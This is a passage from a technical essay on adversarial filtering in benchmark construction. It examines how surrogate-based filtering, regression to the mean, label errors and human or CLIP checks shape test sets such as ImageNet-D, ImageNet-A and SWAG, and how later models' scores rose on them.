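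But the control also undermines the use of ImageNet-D's low scores as evidence about backgrounds, textures and materials. Nobody had put the objects in the control's photographs into strange settings, yet filtering alone lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 57 points, more than the 46 points the model lost between ImageNet and ImageNet-D.

Wrong labels probably explain part of the low scores on the control, ImageNet (Failure). Zhang and colleagues describe a human check for ImageNet-D but none for the control. If 41.4% of the control's photographs have wrong labels, as in Guo's test of the same filter, and CLIP ViT-B/16 was marked wrong on all of them, the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would be about 19%, still slightly below its ImageNet-D score. Wrong labels could therefore account for most of the gap between the two filtered sets, but not for most of the fall from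 68%.

Wrong labels lower the chat models' scores more, because the alternative to the recorded label was CLIP's own answer. If the recorded label is wrong, CLIP's answer may be correct, and a chat model that recognises the object will then pick it and be marked wrong. This could help explain why LLaVA scored well below chance.

The control shows that these models normally score low after filtering, whether or not the setting was deliberately changed. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because ordinary photographs sometimes show objects in unusual places, and a filter may pick out exactly those. To attribute the low score to the setting, a builder would have to show that changing the setting raises the number of failures. ImageNet-D's figures are evidence against this, since its generated images passed the filter less often than ordinary photographs did in Guo's test.

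### Regression to the mean

When people select cases for an extreme result and measure them again, the second result tends to be closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because luck contributed to the first result. Someone who flips a thousand fair coins ten times each will probably find one that lands heads every time. That coin will look rigged, but it should land heads about five times in the next ten flips.

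The filter keeps only images that every surrogate got wrong. Some of them are hard for most models, while others just happened to fool these surrogates. In the pool of hopeless and coin-flip images, a lone surrogate scores zero on the images it failed and a fresh model scores 30% on them, even though both are 95% accurate on the whole pool. A builder who compared the two on the filtered set alone would wrongly conclude that the fresh model was better. Li proves a related result for panels. When the same answers are used to select the images and to compute the score, a model's own vote can never raise its score.

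A surrogate can even get some of its own failures right when it is run again. A conventional classifier gives the same answer each time, but chat models often choose their words partly at random. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six such models three times on the same path-following images. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. A model with a κ of 0.64 that got half the images right on each run would get about 18% of its first-run failures right on the second.

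*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured how much regression to the mean can distort an image test. It studied ImageNet-v2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected to replicate ImageNet's test set. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original, even though its makers had tried to match the difficulty of the two sets. About ten people had looked at each candidate photograph, and the share who agreed with its label was called its selection frequency. The makers used this frequency to pick new photographs that matched the old ones.

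Asking ten people gives only a noisy estimate of a photograph's selection frequency. The new photographs came from a pool in which labels generally fitted less well than in ImageNet, so a candidate's high selection frequency was often due to chance. In the original measurements, the new set's average was slightly higher than the old set's, 73% against 71%. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every photograph to 40 people, the new set's average was lower, 80.7% against 85.2%.

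They also repeated the matching with fewer people per photograph. Going from ten people to five increased the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was causing it. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. Using the new measurements without a further correction left 5.7 points, and a simpler correction left 4.6. By all three estimates, at least half of the classifiers' apparent weakness came from how people had chosen the photographs.

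In ImageNet-v2, the chosen photographs turned out harder than they had seemed. Adversarial filtering has the opposite problem, because it chooses images that seem hard and some turn out easier. The remedy for both is to measure more than once before selecting. *Phantom Gains* (2026) picked problems that a model solved in about half of eight attempts. The average success rate rose only three points, from 52.2% at selection to 55.2% over 128 later attempts. Adding surrogates to a panel similarly reduces the number of images that are in the set by luck, which is why the fresh model's score drops from 30% to 8% as the panel grows from one surrogate to four.

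### Recovering accuracy on the pool

A builder can show the selection effect by publishing the share of the pool that the filter kept and a random sample of the whole pool. Readers can then run any target model on the sample to estimate its accuracy on the pool, and compare that estimate with its score on the filtered set.

The filter kept 5% of the pool of 10,000 images. Suppose a reader tests the target on 1,000 images chosen at random from that pool and it gets 95% right, give or take 1.4 points. On the filtered set it gets 22% right. The target and the surrogate therefore both fail on 78% of the kept images, which is 3.9% of the pool. Since the target fails on about 5% of the pool in total, nearly four-fifths of its errors are among the kept images. If its errors were independent of the surrogate's, only about 5% of them would be. The reader can thus estimate how much the two models'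 errors overlap without testing the rest of the pool or running the surrogate.

A sample drawn only from the discarded images is more efficient. If the kept share is k, then

accuracy on the pool = k × accuracy on the filtered set + (1 − k) × accuracy on the discarded images

The reader already knows the target's accuracy on the filtered set, so only its accuracy on the discarded images needs estimating. In the example, that accuracy is 98.8%, and a sample of 1,000 discarded images would give the target's accuracy on the pool to within about 0.6 points instead of 1.4.

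The same equation shows that a lead on a filtered set may mean little for the whole pool. Suppose the filter keeps 4% of the images and one model beats another by 10 points on them. That lead contributes only 0.4 points to the difference in accuracy on the whole pool. The second model is more accurate overall if it leads by more than about 0.42 points on the discarded images. Li gives a general form of this calculation for differences between models, and suggests labelling a sample of the discarded images to find out which model is more accurate overall.

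People reject some of the images that pass the filter, so a builder needs to report how many images remained before and after this human check. The unfiltered sample needs the same check. Otherwise, the target model will lose points on the sample for the kind of faulty images that people have already removed from the filtered set.

For generated images, all this would take little extra work. Checking 1,000 more pictures is a small job compared with ImageNet-D's human check, in which 679 workers completed 1,540 labelling tasks. Li also recommends that builders name the models on the panel, state the exact rule for keeping an item, and save each model's result on every item. Readers could then use the results for the sampled images to see which surrogate's errors are most like a target's.

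## Wrong and ambiguous images among the failures

Some images fool every surrogate because they don't show the labeled object. If the prompt is "a backpack in a wheat field" and the diffusion model generates only wheat, any classifier that doesn't predict "backpack" is counted as wrong. A filter that keeps only the images surrogates misclassify will keep nearly all of these images and discard most of the correctly labeled ones.

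In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 generated images, 200 lack the requested object. The surrogate gives 190 of these a different label and the other 10 the requested label, perhaps because the background suggests it. It also misclassifies 294 of the 9,800 valid images, or 3%. The table shows how many images from each group remain after the filter, and then after a human check that catches nine in ten of the faulty images and rejects no valid ones.

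| | Pool | Kept by the filter | Left after the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missing | 200 | 190 | 19 |
| Object present | 9,800 | 294 | 294 |
| Share with object missing | 2% | 39% | 6% |

The share of faulty images rises because 95% of them pass the filter, compared with 3% of the valid ones. A stricter filter widens that gap. With four surrogates, perhaps 180 of the faulty images and 98 of the valid ones would fool all of them. Faulty images would then make up 65% of the failures, and 16% of the images left after the same human check. Better surrogates have a similar effect, since they make fewer real mistakes but still can't recognise an object that isn't in the image.

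*EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to make image generators follow complicated prompts, shows how errors can collect among failures. An automatic evaluator marked 227 generated pictures as not matching their prompts, but GPT-5.5 reviewed them and judged that 190, or 84%, did match. The evaluator was at fault, but anyone who looked only at the rejected pictures would have thought poorly of the generator. Low agreement among annotators and an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* suggest that filtered text sets have a similar problem.

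### How often generators get the object wrong

The 2% in the example is close to a rate measured for Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator behind ImageNet-D. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (*GenEval*, 2023) prompted it for photos of single everyday objects, and an object detector found the object in 98% of the pictures. When the prompt named two objects, the detector found both in 51%.

If 2% of ImageNet-D's background images also lacked their object, and CLIP ViT-L/14 failed on 95% of those, they would account for 1.9 points of its 4.21% error rate on that part of the pool, or about 45% of its failures there before anyone checked the images. The true share could be higher, because an object in an unlikely place is probably harder to generate than an object on its own.

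Newer generators follow simple prompts much better than older ones. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures made from GenEval's prompts, which also specify numbers, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got 42.5% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 93.1%, or 96.7% with longer, rewritten prompts. On a harder set of prompts, which combine up to three kinds of object with numbers, attributes and relations, the best model drew everything correctly only 35.8% of the time.

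Generators omit objects more often when prompts name more of them. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Baek, Lew and colleagues found that FLUX.1-dev included every requested object in 81% of pictures when the prompt named two, but in only 18% when it named six. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 82% and 24%. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), human judges found that all five generators failed completely in the category for counts and multiple objects.

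Generators also merge objects or distort their parts. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) used language models to grade pictures made from 48 detailed prompts. These graders found 12 cases of fused, melted or otherwise malformed parts for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 24 for Ideogram 3.0, which also left out 24 requested elements. One picture may contain several of these faults, so the counts are not rates per picture.

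A generator may also draw the right object but not follow the rest of the prompt. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), when asked for paisley-patterned pyramids, spread the pattern over the whole picture. If a generator draws an ordinary nylon backpack for the prompt "A knitted backpack", the label is still correct, but the picture no longer tests texture. It is also easy to classify, so a failure filter will probably discard it. The filter therefore tends to remove pictures that lack the requested texture or background and keep those that lack the requested object.

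### The human check behind ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues wanted every image in ImageNet-D to be valid, show a single class and be of high quality, so graduate students checked the images first. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then did a second check.

Each worker practised on two images that came with the correct answers, then judged up to 20 images per task. Workers answered two yes-or-no questions about each image. The first was whether they could recognise the named object, with a warning that its background, texture, material or style might be rare. The second was whether the object in the image could be used as the named object. An image qualified if the answer to either question was yes.

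Ten workers judged each image. To catch careless answers, Zhang and colleagues mixed test images, called sentinels, into every task. One sentinel was an easy image of the named object that several models had classified correctly. Another showed a different object, such as a ladle when the question was about a chair. Two more images appeared twice, and workers had to give the same answer both times. They threw out the responses of anyone who failed any check. That left 679 workers, who submitted 1,540 tasks and reached 91.09% agreement on images sampled from ImageNet-D.

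The workers may not have seen every image in ImageNet-D. At 20 images each, their 1,540 tasks give at most 30,800 judgements, enough for ten on each of 3,080 images, but the test set has 4,835. Either the workers didn't see some images, or many images received fewer than ten usable judgements. Only the graduate students checked any images that the workers didn't see, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images the students rejected.

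The sentinels are good at catching workers who don't look at the pictures. A worker who always answers yes will fail on the ladle, and one who answers at random will pass all four checks at most one time in 16. But a ladle is easy to tell from a chair, so passing doesn't show that a worker is good at judging doubtful images.

### What score would be perfect?

A flawless classifier might score less than 100% on ImageNet-D, but we can't tell how much less from the 91% agreement figure, because Zhang and colleagues don't define it. If workers accepted 91% of the images and rejected the rest, about 9% of the labels are doubtful, and a flawless classifier marked wrong on all of them would score 91%. If 91% is instead the share of yes answers, about nine in ten workers may have accepted each image. A majority would then have accepted every label, and a flawless classifier could score close to 100%.

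Both ceilings are far above the scores that models get. If 9% of the labels were wrong and CLIP ViT-B/16 was marked wrong on every one of those images, its accuracy on the correctly labelled images would be 24% instead of 21.9%. Wrong labels at that rate can't explain why models do so badly on ImageNet-D, but they would be a serious problem for comparing models that scored 85% or 90%.

The real ceiling could also be lower than 91%, because the workers had an easier task than the classifiers. The questions named the object to look for, whereas the classifiers had to identify it themselves. Neither question covered whether the image showed a second object with its own ImageNet label, so a classifier that named the second object would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

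The question about use is another source of doubt, because it allows an image into the test when a worker can't recognise the object but thinks it would do the job. A small saucepan could serve as a ladle, for example, but "ladle" would be a poor label for a picture of a saucepan. The question makes some sense for a test with strange textures and materials, where an object may look unlike any ordinary example of its kind. Zhang and colleagues' printed examples include a painted ladle that CLIP classified as a mixing bowl and a freckled spatula that it classified as a measuring cup. Ladles and spatulas are also difficult to classify in ordinary photographs, and both are among the ten ImageNet classes on which Meding and colleagues' main network was least accurate.

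Zhang and colleagues don't report how many images qualified on use alone. If they published the answers to the two questions separately, readers could remove those images and see whether the scores changed. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether each picture matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, and used only the first answer to score the generator.

### CLIP checks discard the hard images

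Human checks are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a model to check that each generated image shows its label. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated extra training images to correct a classifier's weak spots, then used a vision-language model to check whether each image had the right label and the requested attributes. Between 70% and 80% of the images passed. They compared their method with others, including one that filters images by CLIP score, which measures how closely an image matches a text. They warn that their own procedure can inherit and amplify the filtering model's biases.

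When the aim is a hard test, the main bias is that the checker rejects valid images it can't recognise. Suppose the builder of the 10,000-image pool kept only the images to which the surrogate gave the requested label. That would leave 9,506 valid images and only 10 faulty ones, but it would remove all 294 valid images that the surrogate misclassified. A failure filter using the same surrogate would then reject every remaining image.

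Using a different version of CLIP as the checker would keep some of the hard images, but probably not many. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not one of ImageNet-D's surrogates, misclassified 78% of the finished test, so it would have rejected those images even though people had approved them.

This bias does less harm in training data, where easy images can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues raised a ResNet18's accuracy on ImageNet-D from 8.6% to 27.86% by fine-tuning it on images that their surrogates had classified correctly, the kind a CLIP check would keep.

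A builder can make the check more lenient by accepting any image whose CLIP score is above a threshold, even if CLIP ranks another label higher. Ghosh and colleagues found that such a check matched human judgments 80% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 88% of the time. Agreement rates like these can be misleading when nearly all the images are good. If 98% of the images show the requested object, a checker that accepts every image will be right 98% of the time, even though it detects no faults.

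An automatic checker can also become less accurate as generators change. GenEval's evaluator uses an object detector, and CLIP to identify colours. Kamath and colleagues found that its score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was within 3 points of the human score, but its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low. A builder who switched to a newer generator and kept the old checker could lose many good images. Newer checkers have weaknesses too. In *Imag-Eval* (2026), a vision-language model's judgements of whether a picture was cohesive rarely matched people's more than 70% of the time.

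Another option is to check the generator's internal activations for signs that a requested object is missing. Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on FLUX.1-dev's activations, and the best one predicted with 91% accuracy whether a requested object was missing. This kind of check would not need to recognise the object in the finished picture, so it might reject fewer hard images. It would still depend partly on image models, because Baek and colleagues took their training labels from two of them and used only the cases where both agreed.

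### Label problems among failed photographs

Label errors also collect among the failures when the test images are photographs, which have no generator to leave out the object. The share of failures they account for seems to depend on how good the models are.

Meding and colleagues used thirteen fairly weak networks and found that 14.3% of the photographs fooled all of them. They concluded that label errors contribute to this group but don't explain it. Their list of known label errors covered about 6% of the photographs, so those errors could make up at most about 42% of the group. The list was probably incomplete, since Volkov and colleagues later judged about 12% of the labels wrong.

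Meding and colleagues had eight people describe 300 photographs to find out what else made them hard, then set aside those with known label errors. Models averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. They averaged 61% when the objects looked normal and 34% when the viewpoint, size or position was very odd. An odd viewpoint is a fair challenge for a classifier, but a photograph with no main category is a more doubtful test because its label may be correct while other answers are just as good.

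With a much stronger model, label problems made up nearly half of the apparent mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a large vision transformer with 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet, using photographs for which earlier experts had already listed several acceptable labels. This had removed many of the known problems, but the model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers found that in 298 of these (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the recorded label was at fault. The proportion was similar in a sample from ImageNet-v2 (47 of 100) and among the new answers of a second model (92 of 198).

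Some of these cases took research to judge. The model had labelled one yellow car a taxi, and nothing on the car showed whether it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design. Vasudevan and colleagues avoided crowd workers because non-experts find such cases hard to assess. ImageNet-D's workers judged simpler images, of household objects rather than dog breeds, but these were also images on which strong models had failed.

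The panel also sorted the 378 real mistakes. About 78% were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog. Another 14%, or 52 mistakes, were classed as spurious correlations, in which the surroundings may have suggested an object that wasn't there, or the model's answer looked nothing like the labelled object. The original 676 failures therefore included nearly six times as many label problems as possible shortcuts. The ratio could be quite different for ImageNet-D, whose makers deliberately put objects in strange settings.

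Vasudevan and colleagues then built a small filtered set, ImageNet-M. They started with the 155 mistakes they considered obvious to anyone who knew the classes, and kept the 68 photographs on which at least three of four models had made such a mistake. They tried to list every acceptable label for each photograph so that a future model could score 100%. When they tested four more models, they found five answers they had not yet reviewed, one of which was correct.

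## ImageNet-A and the transfer of hardness to later architectures

ImageNet-A was the first image test set built by adversarial filtering, so it has the longest record of scores from later models. Most of the classifiers Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored under 10% on it, but by 2025 one model had reached 92.6%.

### How the filter worked

Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be a bad mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, like calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. They left out classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", and classes that often appear in the background, such as "valley". They downloaded photographs from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where users identify animals, and took the labels from users' tags. They needed these photographs because ImageNet's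 own test set was too small, and for some classes none of its images would have survived the filter.

Both surrogates were ResNet-50s, a widely used convolutional network. One had extra training on the 200 classes alone. The other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, restricted to the relevant 200 of its 1,000 outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues ran each surrogate on ten crops of every photograph, and removed the photograph if either surrogate classified any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence.

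Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up far more often than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues allowed at most 15 photographs per confusion. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then picked clear photographs that each showed only one class. The finished test has 7,500 photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class. The surrogates failed on 8,925 of them, and the cap on confusions cut these to 1,452. The students then chose 80, about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

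Because the cap allowed no more than 15 photographs per confusion, the 1,452 dragonfly photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong answers. The cap also removed five-sixths of the photographs that had fooled the surrogates, mainly examples of the most common mistakes. This made the test more varied, but it also changed the mix of errors, so ImageNet-A doesn't show how often classifiers make each one.

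Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of the photographs correctly, but don't explain how they arrived at the figure.

### The first transfer results

A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch had 2.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 classes.

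A surrogate must score about zero on its own failures, so 2.17% should be compared with zero. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) reports 0.03% for a ResNet-50 with its original published weights, which were probably those of a surrogate, and 1.85% for a plainly retrained one. The retrained model therefore classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly, so very few can be in the test because of chance in one training run. On ImageNet-D, a ResNet50 that differed slightly from the surrogate scored 10.22%. ImageNet-A's stricter rule about crops and confidence may explain the difference.

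Larger and newer networks did better. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the surrogate, scored 6.1%. Res2Net-50, which replaces ResNet-50's building blocks with a newer kind, scored 14.59%. The small and base versions of DeiT, a vision transformer that doesn't use convolutions, scored 19.0% and 28.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that models with quite different designs share weaknesses, and thought better architectures were the most promising way to raise scores. Altering the training images in various ways had brought a ResNet-50 to 7.3% at best, and pretraining it on about ten times as many labelled images to 11.41%.

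Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of architectures was limited because DeiT and the ResNets had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which may give models the same weaknesses whatever their design. They tried other data with a ResNet-50, including photographs of scenes, but pretraining on those gave only 1.56% accuracy on ImageNet-A. They also noted that DeiT's training had included Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and had raised a ResNet-50's score by about 4 points. Some of DeiT's advantage could therefore have come from Mixup instead of its design.

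### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models and plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by at least 8 percentage points for each extra point on ImageNet.

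Taori and colleagues attribute this bend to the filtering. To illustrate, suppose the surrogate is 92% accurate on a pool of 10,000 images, so the filter keeps the 800 it gets wrong. Suppose also that a stronger model makes only mistakes that weaker models make too.

| Model's accuracy on the pool | Errors in the pool | Errors among the 800 kept images | Score on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
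| 88% | 1,200 | 800 | 0% |
| 92% (the surrogate) | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| 94% | 600 | 600 | 25% |
| 96% | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Below 92%, a better model gains nothing on the filtered set, because it improves only on images that the filter removed. Above 92%, each extra point on the pool adds 12.5 points on the filtered set. If the builder had used the 96% model as the surrogate, the bend would have come at 96%, and the 94% model would have scored zero. Real models sometimes miss images that weaker models get right, so models weaker than the surrogate get a few of the filtered images right, but the bend still comes at the surrogate's accuracy.

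The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published fit this account. AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network than ResNet-50, scored 1.77%, and DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%. ImageNet-A scores hardly separate these models, and it's not very surprising that the photographs fool models weaker than the surrogate. Stronger models are more informative targets, and their scores were already rising.

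Accuracy climbs more steeply on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet leaves less room to improve. Ordinary classifiers already score 90% or more on ImageNet photographs of these classes, so they can gain at most 10 points. To reach a perfect score on both tests, such a classifier would have to gain about 10 points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet.

The accuracy trend has no such bend on test sets that were not filtered against a model, such as ImageNet-v2. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-v2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the models followed a smooth trend almost exactly. Accuracy initially dropped much less than on ImageNet-A, but later models closed the gap slowly. In the best case, training on far more data reduced it from 8.6 points to 7.5.

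Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the kinds of model that exist when the tests are made. They had just a few years of results, but later scores support this conclusion.

### Scores in 2025

*DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model of the same name and compares it with other large models on ImageNet-A. The researchers used linear probes, leaving each network unchanged and training only a final layer on ImageNet. All models in the table received images of 448 or 512 pixels a side. Scores are in percent.

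| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G/14 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3 7B/16 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 89.1 | 84.6 | 78.6 |
| DINOv2 g/14 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 66.4 |
| EVA-CLIP 18B/14 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 71.9 |
| AIMv2 3B/14 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Web-DINO 7B/14 | 85.9 | 71.6 | 69.7 |
| Franca g/14 | 84.8 | 56.5 | 54.5 |

Even the lowest of these scores is twice that of the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested. The top model is Meta's, described in *Perception Encoder* (2025) and trained, like CLIP, to match images with text. It scores even higher without the probe, reaching 92.6% zero-shot according to Hugging Face's *PE Core B16 224* page. That is slightly above the graduate students' estimated 90%, but the estimate is too rough to show that the model is better than people.

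All eight models score higher on ImageNet-A than on ObjectNet, so ObjectNet, the unfiltered test, is now harder for them. Label problems in ObjectNet may account for some of this, and the two tests use different classes. Still, the result fits the difference Taori and colleagues saw between filtered and unfiltered tests.

Researchers still use ImageNet-A. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which is about making models like CLIP harder to attack, tests on it and describes its images as ones that "standard models fail to classify". That was true of standard models in 2019, but it doesn't fit the models in the table well.

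### What raised the scores

Bigger models, more training data, higher-resolution images and new architectures were all introduced over the same few years, so the rise in the best ImageNet-A score can't show which of them mattered. Comparisons that hold some of these factors fixed are more useful.

Gavrikov and Keuper held the architecture fixed by testing 48 ResNet-50s, all trained without outside data and tested on 224×224-pixel images. The table gives some of their results, in percent. The last three networks in the table used newer training recipes from timm and torchvision, two software libraries that distribute trained models.

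| How the ResNet-50 was trained | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 76.15 | 0.03 |
| Plain retraining | 75.81 | 1.85 |
| PixMix, altered training images | 78.09 | 6.25 |
| timm A1 | 80.10 | 11.03 |
| timm A1H | 80.10 | 15.21 |
| torchvision V2 | 80.34 | 16.73 |

A new training recipe alone therefore raised the accuracy of the surrogate's own architecture from about 2% to almost 17%. That is higher than Res2Net-50's score and only about 2 points below DeiT-small's, so the early comparison overstated the effect of architecture. Changes in recipe could have produced much of the apparent progress in design. A1 and A1H also have the same ImageNet accuracy but differ by 4 points on ImageNet-A, so the recipe affects more than general accuracy.

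The best of these ResNet-50s don't seem to have improved by giving up texture. Gavrikov and Keuper tested each network on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They measured shape bias, the share of correct answers that match the shape. People average 0.96, and the torchvision network scored 0.17. A network trained only on pictures with scrambled textures scored 0.81, but classified only 2.39% of ImageNet-A correctly. They found marked gains only among networks that relied heavily on texture, although heavy reliance didn't guarantee a gain. If the photographs had fooled classifiers mainly through misleading textures, the opposite result would have been more likely.

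No ResNet-50 in the study came near the 2025 scores, so something besides the recipe must explain the rest of the improvement. Data is a strong candidate. In the *DINOv3* comparison, DINOv2 and Franca are 25 points apart on ImageNet-A, although both are transformers of the same nominal size, trained without labels and given images of the same size. DINOv3 and Web-DINO both have about 7 billion parameters and are 15 points apart. The obvious remaining differences are the training data and the training method, but these results can't separate their effects.

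Larger models score higher on ImageNet-A when their training is similar. DeiT's tiny, small and base versions scored 7.25%, 19.1% and 28.2% in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. *DINOv3* lists three supervised transformers trained on billions of labelled images, and their scores rose with size from 78.8% to 81.6% and 83.8%. But EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scored no better than the much smaller DINOv2.

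Resolution is the hardest factor to isolate. Meta reports zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet-A of 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% for three sizes of Perception Encoder, but the larger models also take larger images, at 224, 336 and 448 pixels a side. These transformers divide an image into square patches, 196 in the smallest version and 1,024 in the largest. A small insect might cover part of one patch in the smallest version and several patches in the largest. That could be a big advantage on ImageNet-A, and cropping and zooming experiments can test the effect more directly.

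Models trained on web images may have seen some of ImageNet-A's photographs, along with their users' tags, because the photographs were online before the test existed. Gavrikov and Keuper excluded models trained on outside data to avoid such leaks. The published scores don't show how much leakage contributed to the gains.

ImageNet accuracy is no longer a good guide to the ImageNet-A score. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP both get 87.9% on ImageNet but are 7 points apart on ImageNet-A. The large Perception Encoder gets 85.4% on ImageNet zero-shot and 89.3% with a final layer trained on ImageNet, but its ImageNet-A score is 3.6 points lower with that layer. Perhaps the layer learned cues from ImageNet's photographs that fail on ImageNet-A. The two evaluations may also have used different lists of labels, which alone could produce a gap of that size.

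### Whether small networks can find what confuses large ones

ImageNet-A's history seems to conflict with a study of difficulty across model sizes. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues, in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models* (2023), asked whether a cheap network could pick out images that would also trouble an expensive one. They trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts and gave each photograph a confusion score. At each of 100 passes through the training data, they averaged the three networks' probabilities for every label and calculated the entropy of the result:

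entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the average probability of label j. Entropy is zero when the networks put all their probability on one label and grows as the probability spreads over more labels. The confusion score is the average entropy over the 100 passes. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 ranked the photographs in much the same order. Agreement with a large RegNet, a different convolutional design, was a little weaker but still strong. Albiero and colleagues then compared the errors of 18 publicly available ResNets, RegNets and vision transformers with the scores from the small networks. Every model made more errors on photographs with higher scores. The team recommends using small networks to assemble hard tests for large ones.

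In the same results, larger models and those with more pretraining made fewer errors across the range of confusion scores. So the order of difficulty carried over from small models to large ones, while the error rate at a given difficulty fell. This is consistent with the ImageNet-A results. Perception Encoder may well classify more than nine in ten ImageNet-A photographs correctly and still have a higher error rate on them than on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

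Confusion also differs from failure. If all three ResNet-50s classify a dragonfly as a banana with high confidence, the photograph gets a low confusion score, but a failure filter keeps it. The same is true of a clear photograph with a wrong label. Albiero and colleagues mainly tested whether networks give uncertain predictions on the same images. Their results show that this is related to whether networks make the same errors, but it can't replace a direct test of transfer.

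Training harder on difficult images did little for a small network. When Albiero and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 to do better on its worst group of images, its error rate fell from 81.9% to 80.6% on the more confusing photographs and rose from 25% to 25.8% on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on four-fifths of ImageNet-A, and it still got less than 2% of the remaining fifth right. However, a different training recipe raised the same architecture's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 17%.

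### How long a shared failure lasts

The early transfer results showed that the difficulty of ImageNet-A's photographs didn't depend on the quirks of one training run or on convolutions. But models with different architectures can still share training photographs, training recipes and the size limits of their time. Adding another architecture from the same year would have made the evidence for transfer look stronger without helping much to predict how models would do five years later. To learn about later models, a builder would do better to include targets with different training data and recipes, and to check whether stronger targets score higher, which they already did on ImageNet-A.

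The later scores also suggest that the filter kept few mislabeled photographs. Mislabeled photographs are useless as a test because even a better classifier would be marked wrong on them. Perception Encoder agrees with 92.6% of the labels, so no more than about 7.4% of them should be wrong, unless the model learned some users' mistaken tags. Nearly all the photographs must have contained enough information to identify the object, as the students who selected them intended.

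Perception Encoder's largest version still misses about 555 of the 7,500 photographs, compared with about 5,400 for DeiT-base. To get a hard test again, a builder could collect new photographs and filter them with Perception Encoder. The bend in the accuracy curve would then move to Perception Encoder's accuracy, and the next generation of models would improve from that point.

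## Adversarial filtering in text benchmarks

Builders of text benchmarks have already filtered new tests with the model that solved the old one, in two ways. SWAG and HellaSwag keep each question but replace its wrong answers until a classifier can no longer spot them. AFLite, the method used to build WinoGrande, deletes the predictable questions and leaves the rest unchanged.

### SWAG replaces the wrong answers

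Each question in SWAG describes the start of an event and offers four endings. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending has her put her fingers on the keys. The right endings come from real video captions. Zellers and colleagues had a small language model write 1,023 wrong endings for each question, then searched for the hardest ones to spot:

1. Give each question nine of its wrong endings, and split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
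2. Train a classifier on the training questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test questions, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace up to two per question with endings that it finds more plausible.
4. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models. Three received only the second sentence, and the fourth used only the lengths of the texts and how predictable their wording was. None of them could infer what would happen next in the scene, so they had to rely on style. ImageNet-D's surrogates, by contrast, could classify an image correctly by recognising the object. The text classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

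People scored 88% on the finished test, and the best model scored 59%. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) introduced a language model that scored 86%.

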